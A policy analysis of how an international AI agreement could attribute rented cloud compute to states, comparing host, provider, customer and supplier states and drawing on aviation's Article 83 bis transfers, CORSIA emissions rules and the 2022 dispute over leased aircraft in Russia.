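# Flag State, State of the Operator and Nuclear Obligations as Models for Attributing Rented AI Compute

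## What does it mean to attribute rented compute to a state?

Compute attribution means assigning computing power, or what someone does with it, to a particular state. The computing power comes from AI chips, the specialised processors that developers use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how states could check one another's compliance with rules on work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. An agreement with such rules must specify which state each chip counts against, or which state has to monitor it.

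Attributing compute to a state is simple when a company builds a data center in its own country and uses it itself. Often, though, the chips are in one country, a company from a second runs them, and a customer from a third rents them. Aviation, shipping and the nuclear trade faced similar problems decades ago, with leased aircraft, ships under foreign flags and uranium processed in several countries. Each developed its own way of identifying the responsible state.

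### Who owns, runs and rents the chips

Cloud compute is computing power in a data center that a customer rents and uses remotely. The customer signs a contract, receives login details, sends its data and programs to the machines and collects the results, but never takes possession of the hardware. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins explain in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that some companies own private clusters (sets of linked chips that work together), which they use for their own AI work or rent to another firm. Public cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud sell capacity on demand to many customers who share it.

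The building and the servers can also belong to different companies. ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed*, a Russian-language account of a Bloomberg report, describes such a case in Malaysia. Bridge Data Centres, which the American investment firm Bain Capital controls, ran the site, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, was its tenant. U.S. officials suspected Megaspeed of giving Chinese customers illegal access to chips made by the American designer Nvidia, which Megaspeed denies. Bridge ended the arrangement and said it would pass all 68.4 megawatts of Megaspeed's reserved capacity to Zenlayer, a cloud company from Los Angeles, so an American company would replace a Singaporean one as the seller of computing at the same site.

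Rentals also differ in what the customer buys. In a bare-metal rental, the customer takes whole machines and runs its own software on them, while the provider supplies power, cooling and repairs. In a managed service, the provider runs both the machines and the software, and the customer submits work, such as a training job or a batch of questions for a model, and receives the output. A bare-metal customer therefore controls a known set of chips for a known period, whereas a managed-service customer controls no particular chip, and its work may run on different machines from one hour to the next. Providers also see less of what bare-metal customers do, which affects who can usefully be put in charge of inspection.

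### Four states with a claim

The host state is the state where the data center is located. The provider's state is where the company that runs the data center or sells the cloud service has its principal place of business. The customer's state is the renting company's home state. The supplier state is the one that exported the chips and attached conditions to them. For most high-end AI chips, this is the United States, because it controls exports of Nvidia's best products.

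One deal from early 2026 involves all of these roles. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to do research and development on a cluster of 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia, worth around $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud would own and run the cluster. Malaysia is the host state, China the customer's state and the United States the supplier state. The provider's state may well be Malaysia too, because the test is where Aolani does its main business, even though it has a Cayman Islands holding structure. Nvidia considered the deal legal, since American rules at the time mainly governed where hardware went, not where anyone used its computing power.

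International law gives more than one of these states a basis for jurisdiction. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, describe two relevant principles. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its own soil. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both can apply to the same data center at once, and which government prevails in practice depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and existing agreements. Lehdonvirta and colleagues put more weight on location. They argue that a state can write laws that reach into foreign data centers, but that it will struggle to enforce them and other states may contest them.

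### Counting, oversight and consent

Attribution can serve three purposes, and they need not point to the same state.

The most familiar use of attribution is counting. If states agree to declare how much compute they have, or to stay under a cap, every chip has to appear in some state's total, and ideally in only one. Which state's total it should appear in depends on what the cap is for. If the worry is that a state's companies will train a dangerous model, the chips should count toward the customer's state, because the customer keeps the model when the rental ends. If the worry is what a government could do in a crisis, it makes more sense to count them toward the host state, which could seize the machines. Baker and colleagues would have organisations declare their ownership and their use of large clusters separately. That would produce two totals for the same chips, and a treaty with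 a cap would still have to choose between them.

Oversight requires some state to inspect the site, demand records and act on violations. Assigning this duty to several states does little harm beyond cost and friction, but assigning it to none is a serious gap. A state's access to the site and records matters more than whether it benefits from the compute. The host state can send inspectors to the site, and the provider's state can order the company to hand over its records wherever the machines are. The customer's state can question its own company but has no authority over the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that a duty to report could also help to settle blame. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice a violation before an international inspectorate does, so its silence would be evidence of complicity. That inference depends on how much the provider can see of its customers'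 work, which is little under bare-metal rental.

A right of consent lets a state refuse a particular use or transfer of something it no longer holds. The United States now claims this right over exported chips. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, put into force a rule on renting computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau and other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already in a foreign data center can need new American authorization if the operator starts serving such companies above a set volume. The United States keeps a say in who uses those chips, but it does not add them to an American total or take on a duty to inspect the data center.

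The Malaysian cluster shows why different states may need to be responsible for different purposes. An agreement could sensibly count the 36,000 chips against China while ByteDance uses them, have Malaysia inspect them and let the United States veto the next renter. If the drafters made one state responsible for all three purposes, they would get at least one wrong. Malaysia would have chips counted against it that were used for another country's research, or China would have to inspect a building in Malaysia.

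### Why a rental is harder to trace than a sale

A sale of chips gives investigators a physical object to trace. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte announced that it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data center, to a buyer in Malaysia, as The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports. A rental leaves no such trail, because the hardware stays in place and only data and programs move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that a company selling computing capacity falls outside the export rules because it ships nothing to the user. BIS (2026) now presents its new rule as a way to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

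The customer's state can also change on paper. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes a Chinese AI developer that rented about 300 servers at a Malaysian data center. In March 2025 four of its engineers flew in from Beijing with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, planning to build a model there and take it home. The developer had earlier rented through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors tightened their checks on end users, the developer registered a Malaysian entity at the data center's request and worked through that instead. An official reading the contracts would have seen a Singaporean customer and then a Malaysian one, although the people doing the work were Chinese throughout.

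The host state also may not know who holds the chips on its soil. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer records so that the authorities could monitor what happens to the hardware.

Changes in who uses a chip also complicate attribution. One chip can serve a bare-metal customer until June and someone else from July, and a managed service can switch it between customers many times a day. These changes don't affect a count by location, but a count by customer requires a record of who used each chip and for how long.

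### A worked example

Suppose a provider from state P runs 100,000 identical AI chips in a host state, H. Over one year the provider has two outside customers, whose nationalities are undisputed. A company from state C rents 40,000 chips as bare metal for the first six months. A company from state D uses a managed service equivalent to 10,000 chips for the whole year. The provider uses the remaining chips itself, including the 40,000 rented chips once the rental ends. A supplier state, S, attached conditions to 60,000 of the chips when it exported them.

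The unit is the chip-year, one chip available for one year. C rents 40,000 chips for half a year, or 20,000 chip-years. D's service comes to 10,000 chip-years. The provider has 50,000 chips all year and another 40,000 for the second half, so its own use is 50,000 + 20,000 = 70,000 chip-years. The cluster supplies 100,000 chip-years in total, however they are divided.

| State | Counted by location | Counted by provider | Counted by customer |
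|---|---|---|---|
| H | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Any one rule gives a correct total if every state uses it, but if states use different rules, the same compute can be counted more than once. Suppose H counts by location, P by provider, and C and D by customer, each of which is a defensible choice. Their declarations add up to 100,000 + 100,000 + 20,000 + 10,000 = 230,000 chip-years, from a cluster that supplied 100,000.

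Under a cap, states are instead tempted to undercount. H can count by provider, since a foreign company runs the chips. P, C and D can count by location, since none of the chips are on their territory. All four then declare zero without misstating any fact, and the whole cluster goes uncounted. Some mixtures of rules omit only part of it. If H, P and D count by customer while C counts by location, the declarations total 80,000 and omit the 20,000 that C rents.

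Compute can also go uncounted when a state stays outside the treaty. If the parties agree to count by location and H does not join, none of the 100,000 chip-years are counted, even though P, C and D have joined. Baker and colleagues warn that a state hosting large amounts of compute could rent it to a party to the agreement, so they treat securing commitments from every such host as a problem to solve.

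C held 40,000 chips for six months, which the annual figures record as 20,000 chip-years. If the treaty instead capped the number of chips a state's companies hold at any one moment, C's peak would be 40,000, D's 10,000 and P's 90,000 in the second half of the year. These peaks sum to 140,000 because they include the same 40,000 chips for both C and P.

S's conditions apply to only 60,000 of the provider's chips, and all the chips are identical. The other 40,000 are just enough to fill C's order, so the provider could serve C entirely from those or entirely from the 60,000. Whether C's 20,000 chip-years fall under S's conditions may therefore depend on which racks the provider assigns. For D, the question may have no stable answer, since its jobs can move between chips. Nuclear traders face the same difficulty when uranium from different suppliers has gone through one plant, and they settle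 it by accounting rules.

### How often the host and the provider differ

The gap between the location column and the provider column would matter little if most data centers had domestic operators. To find out whether they do, Richardson and colleagues searched for data center projects in 193 countries. For each country, they put the same question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and used ordinary searches and industry databases when it found nothing clear. They then checked the entries by hand against news articles, government announcements and industry reports. When they stopped, in the third quarter of 2024, they had 775 projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with $360 billion of existing and planned investment. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services there. Because chip counts are rarely public, they used investment value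 as a proxy for computing capacity.

U.S. companies operate 18% of these projects, but that 18% accounts for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the U.S. shares are 27% and 56%. Chinese companies, including those that operate inside China, account for 8% of projects and 5% of value, and domestic operators for 10% and 11%. For 53% of the projects and 36% of the value, the researchers could not identify an operator. Every AI project with available information on its chips used U.S.-designed chips.

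If a treaty counted compute by provider, about half of the recorded investment, and perhaps more, would be attributed to the United States instead of the host states. The U.S. share would be 48% if none of the unidentified operators were American and 84% if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75% by value.

Richardson and colleagues estimate how much of the world's compute the U.S. government might reach. They take an outside estimate that 54% of it is in the United States, add 48% of the remaining 46%, and arrive at 76%. This is a reasonable first guess at legal reach, but it would be a poor figure for a treaty total because it adds a count by location to a count by provider. Host states would also count the 22 points from foreign sites as compute on their territory, so if every government calculated its share this way, the shares would add up to well over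 100%.

Richardson and colleagues give most of the reasons why the estimates are rough. Investment does not track computing power exactly, since construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. The data include planned sites that may never open. Public information on China is thin, so the Chinese share is probably underestimated. The 775 projects are a sample of what the press and governments chose to announce, and data collection ended almost two years before publication.

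To identify operators, the researchers started with a list of well-known companies, which they treated as operators by default and then checked case by case. The list has ten American companies, twelve Chinese and four from elsewhere. Local firms missing from the list were more likely to be left unidentified, which would make domestic operators look rarer than they are. The list also includes Equinix, an American company that mainly leases space and power to firms that bring their own servers. The researchers may therefore have recorded an Equinix site as American-run when the company controlling the chips is from another country, as at Bridge's building in Malaysia.

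## How does aviation divide responsibility for a leased aircraft?

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, is the basis for the rules of international flying. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets technical standards for airlines and aircraft. Under Article 17, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, called its state of registry. Under Article 18, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in more than one state, but its owner may move it from one register to another. In 2022, Russia disregarded the ban on dual registration for aircraft its airlines had leased from abroad.

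The state of registry is responsible for the aircraft wherever it flies. It issues or validates the certificate of airworthiness and the licences of the pilots and other crew, and it licenses the radio. It must ensure that the aircraft follows the flight rules of whichever country it is flying over. Other states must accept these certificates and licences as long as the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

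A country also has powers over foreign aircraft on its territory. It applies its own flight rules to everyone in its airspace, and it may search a foreign aircraft on landing or departure and inspect its papers. Both the state that registered the aircraft and the state it is visiting therefore oversee a flight abroad. The convention covers only civil aircraft, so it excludes military, customs and police aircraft, which need special authorization to enter another state's airspace.

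A register makes aircraft easy to count. Aircraft that fly internationally must display their nationality and registration marks, and on request a state must tell any other party to the convention who owns an aircraft on its register. Chips have no comparable register, which is why Malaysia's trade minister had to ask Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers. The aircraft register is less useful for finding out who uses an aircraft. Article 19 leaves the conditions of registration to national law, and the convention doesn't require the owner or the airline to come from the state of registry.

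### Why leasing strained the system

In 1944 few airlines flew aircraft that belonged to someone else. Von Erlach's *Public Law Aspects of Lease, Charter and Interchange of Aircraft* (1990) dates the change to the mid-1960s. Leasing gave airlines access to recent technology without the price of new aircraft. Guinness Peat Aviation, one of the two main leasing companies of the time, grew from about 20 aircraft in 1983 to 165 in early 1989 and ordered another 308 that year. Today leasing companies own roughly half of the world's airliners, by common industry estimates. Many of those aircraft are registered in the airline's own country, so the leased share overstates how often the country of registration differs from the airline's country.

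Oversight becomes difficult when an aircraft is registered in one state and the airline has its principal place of business in another, the state of the operator. The aircraft might fly for years from an airport thousands of kilometres from the inspectors responsible for it. The state of the operator is near the airline's offices, crews and maintenance records, but the 1944 Chicago Convention gave the oversight duties to the state of registry and did not provide for transferring them. National standards also differed, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same aircraft.

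Some arrangements involved more than two countries. Learmount, writing in *Flight International*, quotes James Busey, a former head of the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, who asked in 1990 how regulators could monitor an aircraft owned by a company in one country, operated by an airline in another, maintained by someone else, and possibly flown by a crew from a fourth country.

### The first remedy was delegation

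Von Erlach traces the legal history back to 1961, when a diplomatic conference in Guadalajara, called to settle questions of private air law, asked ICAO to study the safety problem as well. An ICAO subcommittee then considered amending the convention and letting the state of registry delegate its work through special agreements. It recommended neither, because it did not think the problem urgent. Its members also worried, correctly, that an amendment would take a long time to ratify.

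By 1971 Britain, the United States and the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, were pressing for an amendment to the convention. A commission of the ICAO Assembly agreed that the convention itself was the root of the problem. ICAO's governing Council nevertheless chose a lighter measure and added a note to three of the annexes, the technical standards that accompany the convention. The note urged any state of registry that could not carry out its duties properly to delegate them to the state of the operator, if that state accepted.

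The Council described this delegation as "a matter of practical convenience" that left everyone's duties under the convention unchanged. If the operator's state did the inspections badly, the state of registry was still in breach of its treaty duty. The arrangement also did not bind other states, which had no obligation, for example, to treat the operator's state as responsible after an accident. Article 33 requires states to recognise certificates and licences that the state of registry has issued or validated, and a private agreement between two governments could not extend that requirement to documents issued by the operator's state.

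Only an amendment could fix both defects. The ICAO Assembly adopted one, Article 83 bis, on 6 October 1980 with no votes against. ICAO's *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1980) required ratification by 98 states, two-thirds of ICAO's members at the time, and this took almost 17 years. Von Erlach, writing at the start of 1990, found nothing controversial in the text and urged governments to stop hesitating. The amendment came into force on 20 June 1997. Even then, Learmount found two large leasing companies that had not heard of the ratification and some governments that had not received ICAO's notice.

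In *Article 83 bis and the Registration of Aeronautical Agreements*, Vaugeois (2026) counts 182 parties to Article 83 bis as of February 2026. The other 11 of ICAO's 193 member states are not parties.

### What Article 83 bis allows

Paragraph (a) applies when an operator whose principal place of business is in one party to the convention flies an aircraft registered in another. The operator must have the aircraft through a lease, charter, interchange (in which airlines pass aircraft between them) or similar arrangement. If the operator has no principal place of business, its permanent residence is used instead.

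In those cases the two states may agree to transfer all or part of the state of registry's duties under four provisions of the convention. ICAO's detailed standards explain what each provision involves, and Vaugeois lists which standards apply to which provision.

| Provision | Duty of the state of registry | Detailed standards |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | See that the aircraft obeys the flight rules wherever it is | Annex 2, on the rules of the air |
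| Article 30 | License the radio equipment and the crew members who use it | Annexes 1 and 6 for the crew; no annex covers the equipment licence |
| Article 31 | Issue or validate the certificate of airworthiness | Annex 8 on the certificate and continuing airworthiness; parts of Annex 6 on equipment, maintenance and records |
| Article 32(a) | Issue or validate the licences of pilots and other crew | Annex 1 on licensing; parts of Annex 6 on qualifications |

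States can transfer only the duties listed in the table. Nationality is not one of them, so an Australian aircraft remains Australian even if Australia transfers every listed duty. Australia would still have to report who owns the aircraft. It would also keep its right under Article 26 to send observers to an accident inquiry abroad, although the ICAO subcommittee of the 1960s had studied that article too. If a treaty counted aircraft by register, each state's total would be the same before and after a transfer. States could likewise transfer the duty to inspect a compute cluster without having to decide again which state's total includes it.

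ICAO's *Safety Aspects of Economic Liberalization and Article 83 bis* (2015) describes Article 83 bis as an umbrella provision that leaves every duty with the state of registry until the two governments sign a specific agreement. Both must be parties to the amendment that added the article, as Bermuda's aviation regulator, BCAA (2025), notes in its brochure for operators. Paragraph (c) extends the arrangement to aircraft that several states operate jointly.

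The words "all or part" let governments divide the duties according to what each can do. A regulator with experience of one type of aircraft may want to keep certifying it while the airline's home regulator supervises the pilots. But some duties are hard to separate. For example, a regulator that approves the maintenance programme needs the maintenance records. ICAO's guidance therefore groups the duties into packages and shows how they are linked.

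### When other countries have to accept it

Suppose an aircraft registered in Australia lands in a third country, and its pilot presents a licence from the Philippines. Under the 1944 rules the inspector could object, because Australia should have issued or validated that licence. Under paragraph (b) of Article 83 bis, the inspector must accept the licence once Australia and the Philippines have registered their agreement to transfer licensing duties with ICAO and ICAO has published it, or once either state has told the third country directly that the agreement exists and what it covers. Until then, the transfer binds only the two states that signed it.

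Delegation had never provided this protection, but it applies only in states that have accepted the amendment. ICAO collects letters from the other states about how they treat such aircraft in their airspace and publishes them in its *Article 83 bis Repository*. In 2015 an ICAO task force recommended urging those states not to stop such aircraft from flying while they considered ratification. Only 11 states have yet to accept the amendment.

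### Why ICAO insists on the word "transfer"

When a state of registry delegates its duties, it remains responsible for the work that others do in its name. When it transfers duties under Article 83 bis, it "shall be relieved of responsibility" for them. Vaugeois, a lawyer at ICAO, lists "transfer not delegation" among the points that governments should settle before they negotiate. Turcot explains in *Using ICAO's Enhanced Tools for the Implementation of Article 83 bis* that, after a transfer, the operator's state applies its own law to the aircraft, whereas a delegate would apply the law of the state of registry.

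Without a supporting clause in national law, a regulator could accept a duty by treaty and have no legal power to carry it out. Australia has such a clause. *(OPS.27) Article 83 bis agreement* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), explains that the country's aviation act can apply Australian rules to a foreign aircraft or stop them applying to an Australian one. For example, if a Philippine aircraft flies only within Australia, an agreement with the Philippines may leave it subject to Australian legislation alone.

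In practice, the state of registry is relieved of less responsibility than the article suggests. Vaugeois includes monitoring the other state's oversight among the state of registry's continuing tasks, and the operator's state may not pass the duties on without the state of registry's consent. The state of registry has good reason to keep monitoring, because it usually retains some of the duties and gets back the others when the lease ends, along with an aircraft whose condition depends on how well another government supervised the maintenance.

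### One agreement, from the lease to the cockpit

CASA's guide includes a model agreement that can be applied to an example. Suppose an Australian company leases an airliner, without crew, to an airline in the Philippines for eight years, and the aircraft stays on the Australian register.

The Australian company that holds the registration, the Philippine airline and the two countries' regulators all have to be involved before anyone drafts an agreement. They consider whether an agreement is the best way to keep effective control of this particular aircraft. Each government also has to check that its own law allows the transfer, and Australia has to judge whether the Philippine regulator can do the work.

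The heads of the two regulators then sign an agreement. In CASA's model, the Philippines takes over supervising compliance with the rules of the air, the crew licences that it issues or validates, and the registry's duties under Annex 6, which covers how airlines operate aircraft. Australia keeps its duties under Annex 8, which covers airworthiness. The only airworthiness task that moves to the Philippines is approving the smaller maintenance stations that the airline uses away from its main base. Because Annexes 6 and 8 overlap on maintenance, a schedule assigns each disputed task to one regulator. Another schedule lists the aircraft by type, registration mark and serial number, so the agreement covers only those aircraft.

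CASA also requires an exchange of letters, in which Australia asks the Philippines to take on the duties and the Philippines confirms that it will. Two more documents cover the handover arrangements and airworthiness in detail. CASA calls one of them a "delegations agreement", using the older term in its guide to the newer arrangement.

Under CASA's procedure, the state of registry then registers the agreement. An Australian official uploads it to ICAO's online register, certifies the copy as true, marks which duties have been transferred and enters the aircraft's details. Once the Philippine authorities review and approve the entry, the system issues a registration number. The states can add or remove aircraft at any time afterwards, so they don't have to negotiate again whenever the airline leases another one (ICAO, 2022). CASA also publishes a notice in Australia's official gazette.

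Inspectors on the tarmac also need to be able to see the agreement. ICAO scheduled a new standard for November 2020 requiring the aircraft to carry a certified copy of a one-page summary while the agreement lasts. The summary names both states and a contact in each, the start and end dates of the lease, the aircraft's marks and serial number, and the annexes whose duties have been transferred. CASA's model calls for a copy of the whole agreement on board, in English and the other country's language, along with a copy of the airline's operating certificate. An inspector in a third country can then see, without calling anyone, that the pilots' licences should come from the Philippines and the airworthiness certificate from Australia.

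During the lease the regulators meet, initially every six months, to review their inspectors' findings. CASA may also audit the Philippine regulator's work after reasonable notice and see its files on the airline. If the airline wants to sub-lease the aircraft, the Philippine authorities must tell CASA first. That clause deals with a risk that also exists in cloud computing, where a customer can resell capacity to someone the original provider never checked.

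### Who is in control of the flight

The state of the operator depends on who has operational control, which CASA defines as control over whether a flight begins, continues, diverts or ends. An airline exercises this control under an air operator certificate, the permit its home state issues for commercial flying, and that state must supervise everything the airline does under the certificate.

In a dry lease, the aircraft comes without a crew. ICAO's *Aircraft Lease Arrangements for Commercial Air Transport* assigns full operational responsibility to the lessee, the airline renting the aircraft. The lessee adds the aircraft to its own operator certificate and flies it with its own pilots, so the lessee's state is the state of the operator. The bareboat charter is a similar arrangement in shipping.

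In a wet lease, the company that provides the aircraft (the lessor) also supplies the crew, maintenance and insurance. It normally keeps operational control and flies under its own certificate, so its state is the state of the operator, even though another airline sells the tickets. The lessor is commonly an airline with aircraft on its home register. In that case, the state of registry is also the state of the operator, and no responsibilities need to be transferred between states.

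This is one reason ICAO's task force recommended Article 83 bis agreements mainly for long dry leases. Wet leases, charters and interchanges also qualify in theory, but an agreement takes several rounds of documents between two governments, which is hard to justify for a lease of a few weeks unless it recurs every season.

In cloud computing, bare-metal rental roughly resembles a dry lease, and a managed service a wet lease. But an airline usually bases a dry-leased aircraft in its own country, where its own regulator can inspect it, while rented chips stay in the host state. Transferring inspection duties to the customer's state would therefore give them to a regulator in a different country from the chips.

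### How much use states have made of it

By late October 2015, ICAO had registered 365 Article 83 bis agreements, 23 of them that year. It had also registered 5,262 other aviation agreements, mostly between two governments on the routes their airlines may fly. ICAO's *Manual on the implementation of Article 83 bis* (2017) reports 412 Article 83 bis agreements by the end of 2016 and describes this as relatively few given how fast leasing had grown.

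The number of agreements is a weak measure of how many leased aircraft have clear oversight. One agreement can cover many aircraft, and a lessor can avoid needing an agreement by moving the aircraft to the register of the airline's country.

According to the 2017 manual, ICAO's audits of its members' safety oversight found many agreements that did not meet the article's requirements. Most parties had also not changed their national rules to allow for transferred duties. Inspectors in such a country might still demand a licence from the state of registry, and its regulator might have no authority over a foreign aircraft it had agreed to supervise. Ratification took 17 years and did not by itself make the system work.

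ICAO can do little about a bad agreement, because it has no legal authority to review the substance of what states register. A working group of its legal committee blamed governments' poor understanding of the article and of leasing, not the article's wording, and this led to the task force, the manual and the online register. Vaugeois reports that 111 states had named officials to use the register by February 2026. The register makes agreements easier to find and gives both governments a say over each entry, but an agreement that divides the duties badly can still be registered. ICAO's more recent guidance on leasing still lists incompatible regulations among the states involved as a problem.

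### How aviation counts emissions

Article 83 bis settles who supervises an aircraft. A separate rule for counting emissions is part of ICAO's Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), under which airlines buy carbon credits to cover part of the growth in emissions from international flights. The rule, in Annex 16, Volume IV, assigns each flight to an operator and each operator to a state.

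The flight plan determines which operator is responsible for a flight's emissions. If the flight's identification in the plan includes an airline's three-letter ICAO code, that airline is responsible. If the plan shows only the aircraft's registration mark, responsibility falls to the operator that lists the aircraft on its operating certificate. If neither method identifies an operator, the aircraft's owner counts as the operator.

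An operator with an ICAO code is assigned to the state that notified ICAO of the code. If it has no code, it is assigned to the state that issued its operating certificate, and if it has no certificate either, to the state where it is registered as a company. The aircraft's nationality does not affect this. The Philippine airline's emissions are therefore assigned to the Philippines from the first day of the lease, whether or not Australia signs an Article 83 bis agreement.

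Under a wet lease, the two systems can assign the same aircraft to different states. Suppose a lessor from state B flies an aircraft on state A's register for an airline from state C, and the flight plan uses the airline's code. The aircraft has A's nationality, B supervises the operation, and the emissions are attributed to the airline from C. Each assignment is correct for its purpose, so no one has to choose one state for all purposes. The counting rule is easy to apply because every flight plan already contains the necessary information. However, the result depends on whose code the companies decide to use. This matters little while each of them must report under the same scheme, but it would matter more if one state had a tighter limit than another.

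Under CORSIA, the airline has to buy the credits, while its state approves its monitoring plan, checks its reports and forwards the figures to ICAO. States have no national caps. A flight needs credits only if the countries at both ends take part in the scheme, so a country that stays out exempts every route to and from its airports from offsetting, including those that foreign airlines fly.

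## Did the aviation arrangement hold when states fell out?

Shared oversight under Article 83 bis depends on two regulators exchanging records and accepting each other's decisions. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, that cooperation broke down for most of the foreign-owned aircraft in Russia. Within three weeks, Bermuda and Ireland, where the aircraft were registered, withdrew the aircraft's permission to fly. Russia kept them in service and entered them on its own register as well.

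### Who oversaw the leased fleet

Aviation Week's *Irish Regulator Pulls Airworthiness Certificates For Russian Fleet* counts 760 Russian-operated aircraft on foreign registers, 720 of them in Bermuda, a British overseas territory. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *Article 83bis Agreement Bermuda-Russian Federation* (2022) puts the Bermuda figure at over 700, flown by 30 Russian airlines. Ireland had another 35.

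Foreign leasing companies owned fewer aircraft than that. ICAO's *Infractions of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2022), a Council paper to the Assembly, puts the number owned by Irish leasing companies at 515, worth about $10 billion by industry estimates. The register count is probably higher because it includes aircraft regardless of owner, and Russian airlines also leased from Russian companies. The English judge Butcher (2025), in *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, records that Aeroflot, the largest Russian airline, leased 81 of its 183 aircraft from Russian lessors.

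Bermuda, with Britain's authorization, made an Article 83 bis agreement with Russia in 1999. Russia took over crew licensing (Annex 1) and the rules of the air (Annex 2), while Bermuda kept airworthiness (Annex 8). This split is close to the one in CASA's model agreement. Ireland also had transfer arrangements with Russia, and its regulator likewise issued the certificates of airworthiness itself.

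### From sanctions to a second register

The United States tightened its export controls on the day of the invasion, and the European Union and Britain followed by 1 March. The EU rules banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end existing leases. AerCap, an Irish company and the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked its Russian customers on 26 February to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland. It began ending the leases on 2 March, and other lessors did the same.

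Russia's aviation agency prepared to keep the aircraft. On 4 March its officials told airlines to apply to add their foreign-registered aircraft to the Russian register. A day later the agency advised airlines to stop flying such aircraft abroad, because foreign authorities might seize them. On 10 March a government ban on exporting aircraft and engines took effect.

Two days later, Bermuda announced that it was suspending the certificates of airworthiness of every aircraft under the agreement from 23:59 UTC on 12 March, or on landing for those in the air. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority's *The Provisional Suspension of Certificates of Airworthiness* (2022) explains that the regulator could no longer be satisfied that the aircraft met its requirements. Sanctions prevented Airbus and Boeing from giving Russian airlines current safety data, and they cut off spare parts and maintenance.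 EU rules also restricted Bermuda's inspections and audits, and British travel advice was that Bermuda's inspectors would not be safe in Russia. Some airlines had kept flying aircraft after the leases ended, and Bermuda considered those aircraft's certificates to have lapsed already.

The notice does not identify a defect in any particular aircraft. Bermuda lost its ability to oversee the fleet largely because Western governments, including Britain's, had imposed sanctions. Russia's aviation agency complained on 5 March that the restrictions violated the Chicago Convention. The safety reasoning still seems sound, since a regulator that can't inspect an aircraft or check its maintenance has no good basis for certifying it. The Irish Aviation Authority cancelled its certificates for similar reasons, and Aviation Week reports that it confirmed this on 15 March. It also ended all its transfer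 arrangements with Russia, according to The Irish Times' *At least 15 Irish-registered aircraft added to Russia’s jet registry*.

Russia then replaced the foreign approvals with its own. President Putin signed a law on 14 March that let the aviation agency issue certificates of airworthiness for foreign-leased aircraft. The next day the government said it was suspending the 1999 agreement. Resolution 411 took effect on 23 March and allowed Russia to register a leased aircraft without its owner's consent and without proof that it had left its previous register. Vitaly Savelyev, the transport minister, told senators that the purpose was to forbid airlines to return the aircraft. He said Russia had already moved almost 800 of them to its own register. That is more than Aviation Week's count of the whole foreign-registered fleet, so his figure is probably approximate.

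Russia had registered aircraft that were still on the Bermudan and Irish registers, although Article 18 of the Chicago Convention rules out double registration. Bermuda and Ireland both insisted that they would remove an aircraft from their registers only at its owner's request. The Irish regulator published a list of 28 aircraft whose certificates it had cancelled, 24 of which also had Russian marks. Bermuda and Russia now disagreed about every basic duty for the aircraft on Bermuda's register.

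| Question | Before the invasion | Bermuda's position after Russia suspended the agreement | Russia's position after re-registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose nationality does the aircraft have? | Bermuda's | Bermuda's | Russia's |
| Who certifies that it is airworthy? | Bermuda | Bermuda, which had suspended the certificate | Russia |
| Who licenses the pilots? | Russia | Bermuda | Russia |

### Could Bermuda take its duties back?

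Bermuda could ground the fleet in law without taking back any duties, because it had kept responsibility for airworthiness. If it had transferred that too, it would first have had to end or suspend the agreement. Until then, other parties to Article 83 bis could have been bound to recognise certificates issued in Moscow. A registry state that wants to be able to ground an aircraft therefore has a strong reason to keep responsibility for the certificate of airworthiness, even if it leaves everything else to the operator's state.

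When Russia suspended the agreement, the duties that Bermuda had transferred legally returned to it at once, but it had no practical means of carrying them out. It was again responsible for licensing the crews of more than 700 aircraft in a country its inspectors could not safely enter. Bermuda's regulator described the suspension's effect as small, since the aircraft had no valid certificates anyway. The main change was that a Russian licence no longer entitled a pilot to fly a Bermudan aircraft.

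The suspensions did not stop flights inside Russia. Savelyev reported that airlines carried 95 million passengers in 2022, down from 111 million in 2021. The government subsidised domestic travel and closed some airports during the year, so the fall is a poor measure of the suspensions' effect. Even in 2021, 87.5 million passengers, or 79%, travelled within the country, where no foreign inspector would ask to see a certificate.

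### Location decided which aircraft came back

Owners mainly recovered aircraft that were outside Russia or flew abroad in time. For example, on 4 March the leasing company Dubai Aerospace Enterprise (DAE) ended its leases of two aircraft to the Russian airline Nordwind. On 8 March, one flew to Mexico City, where DAE later recovered it, and the other flew to Hong Kong but then returned to Russia.

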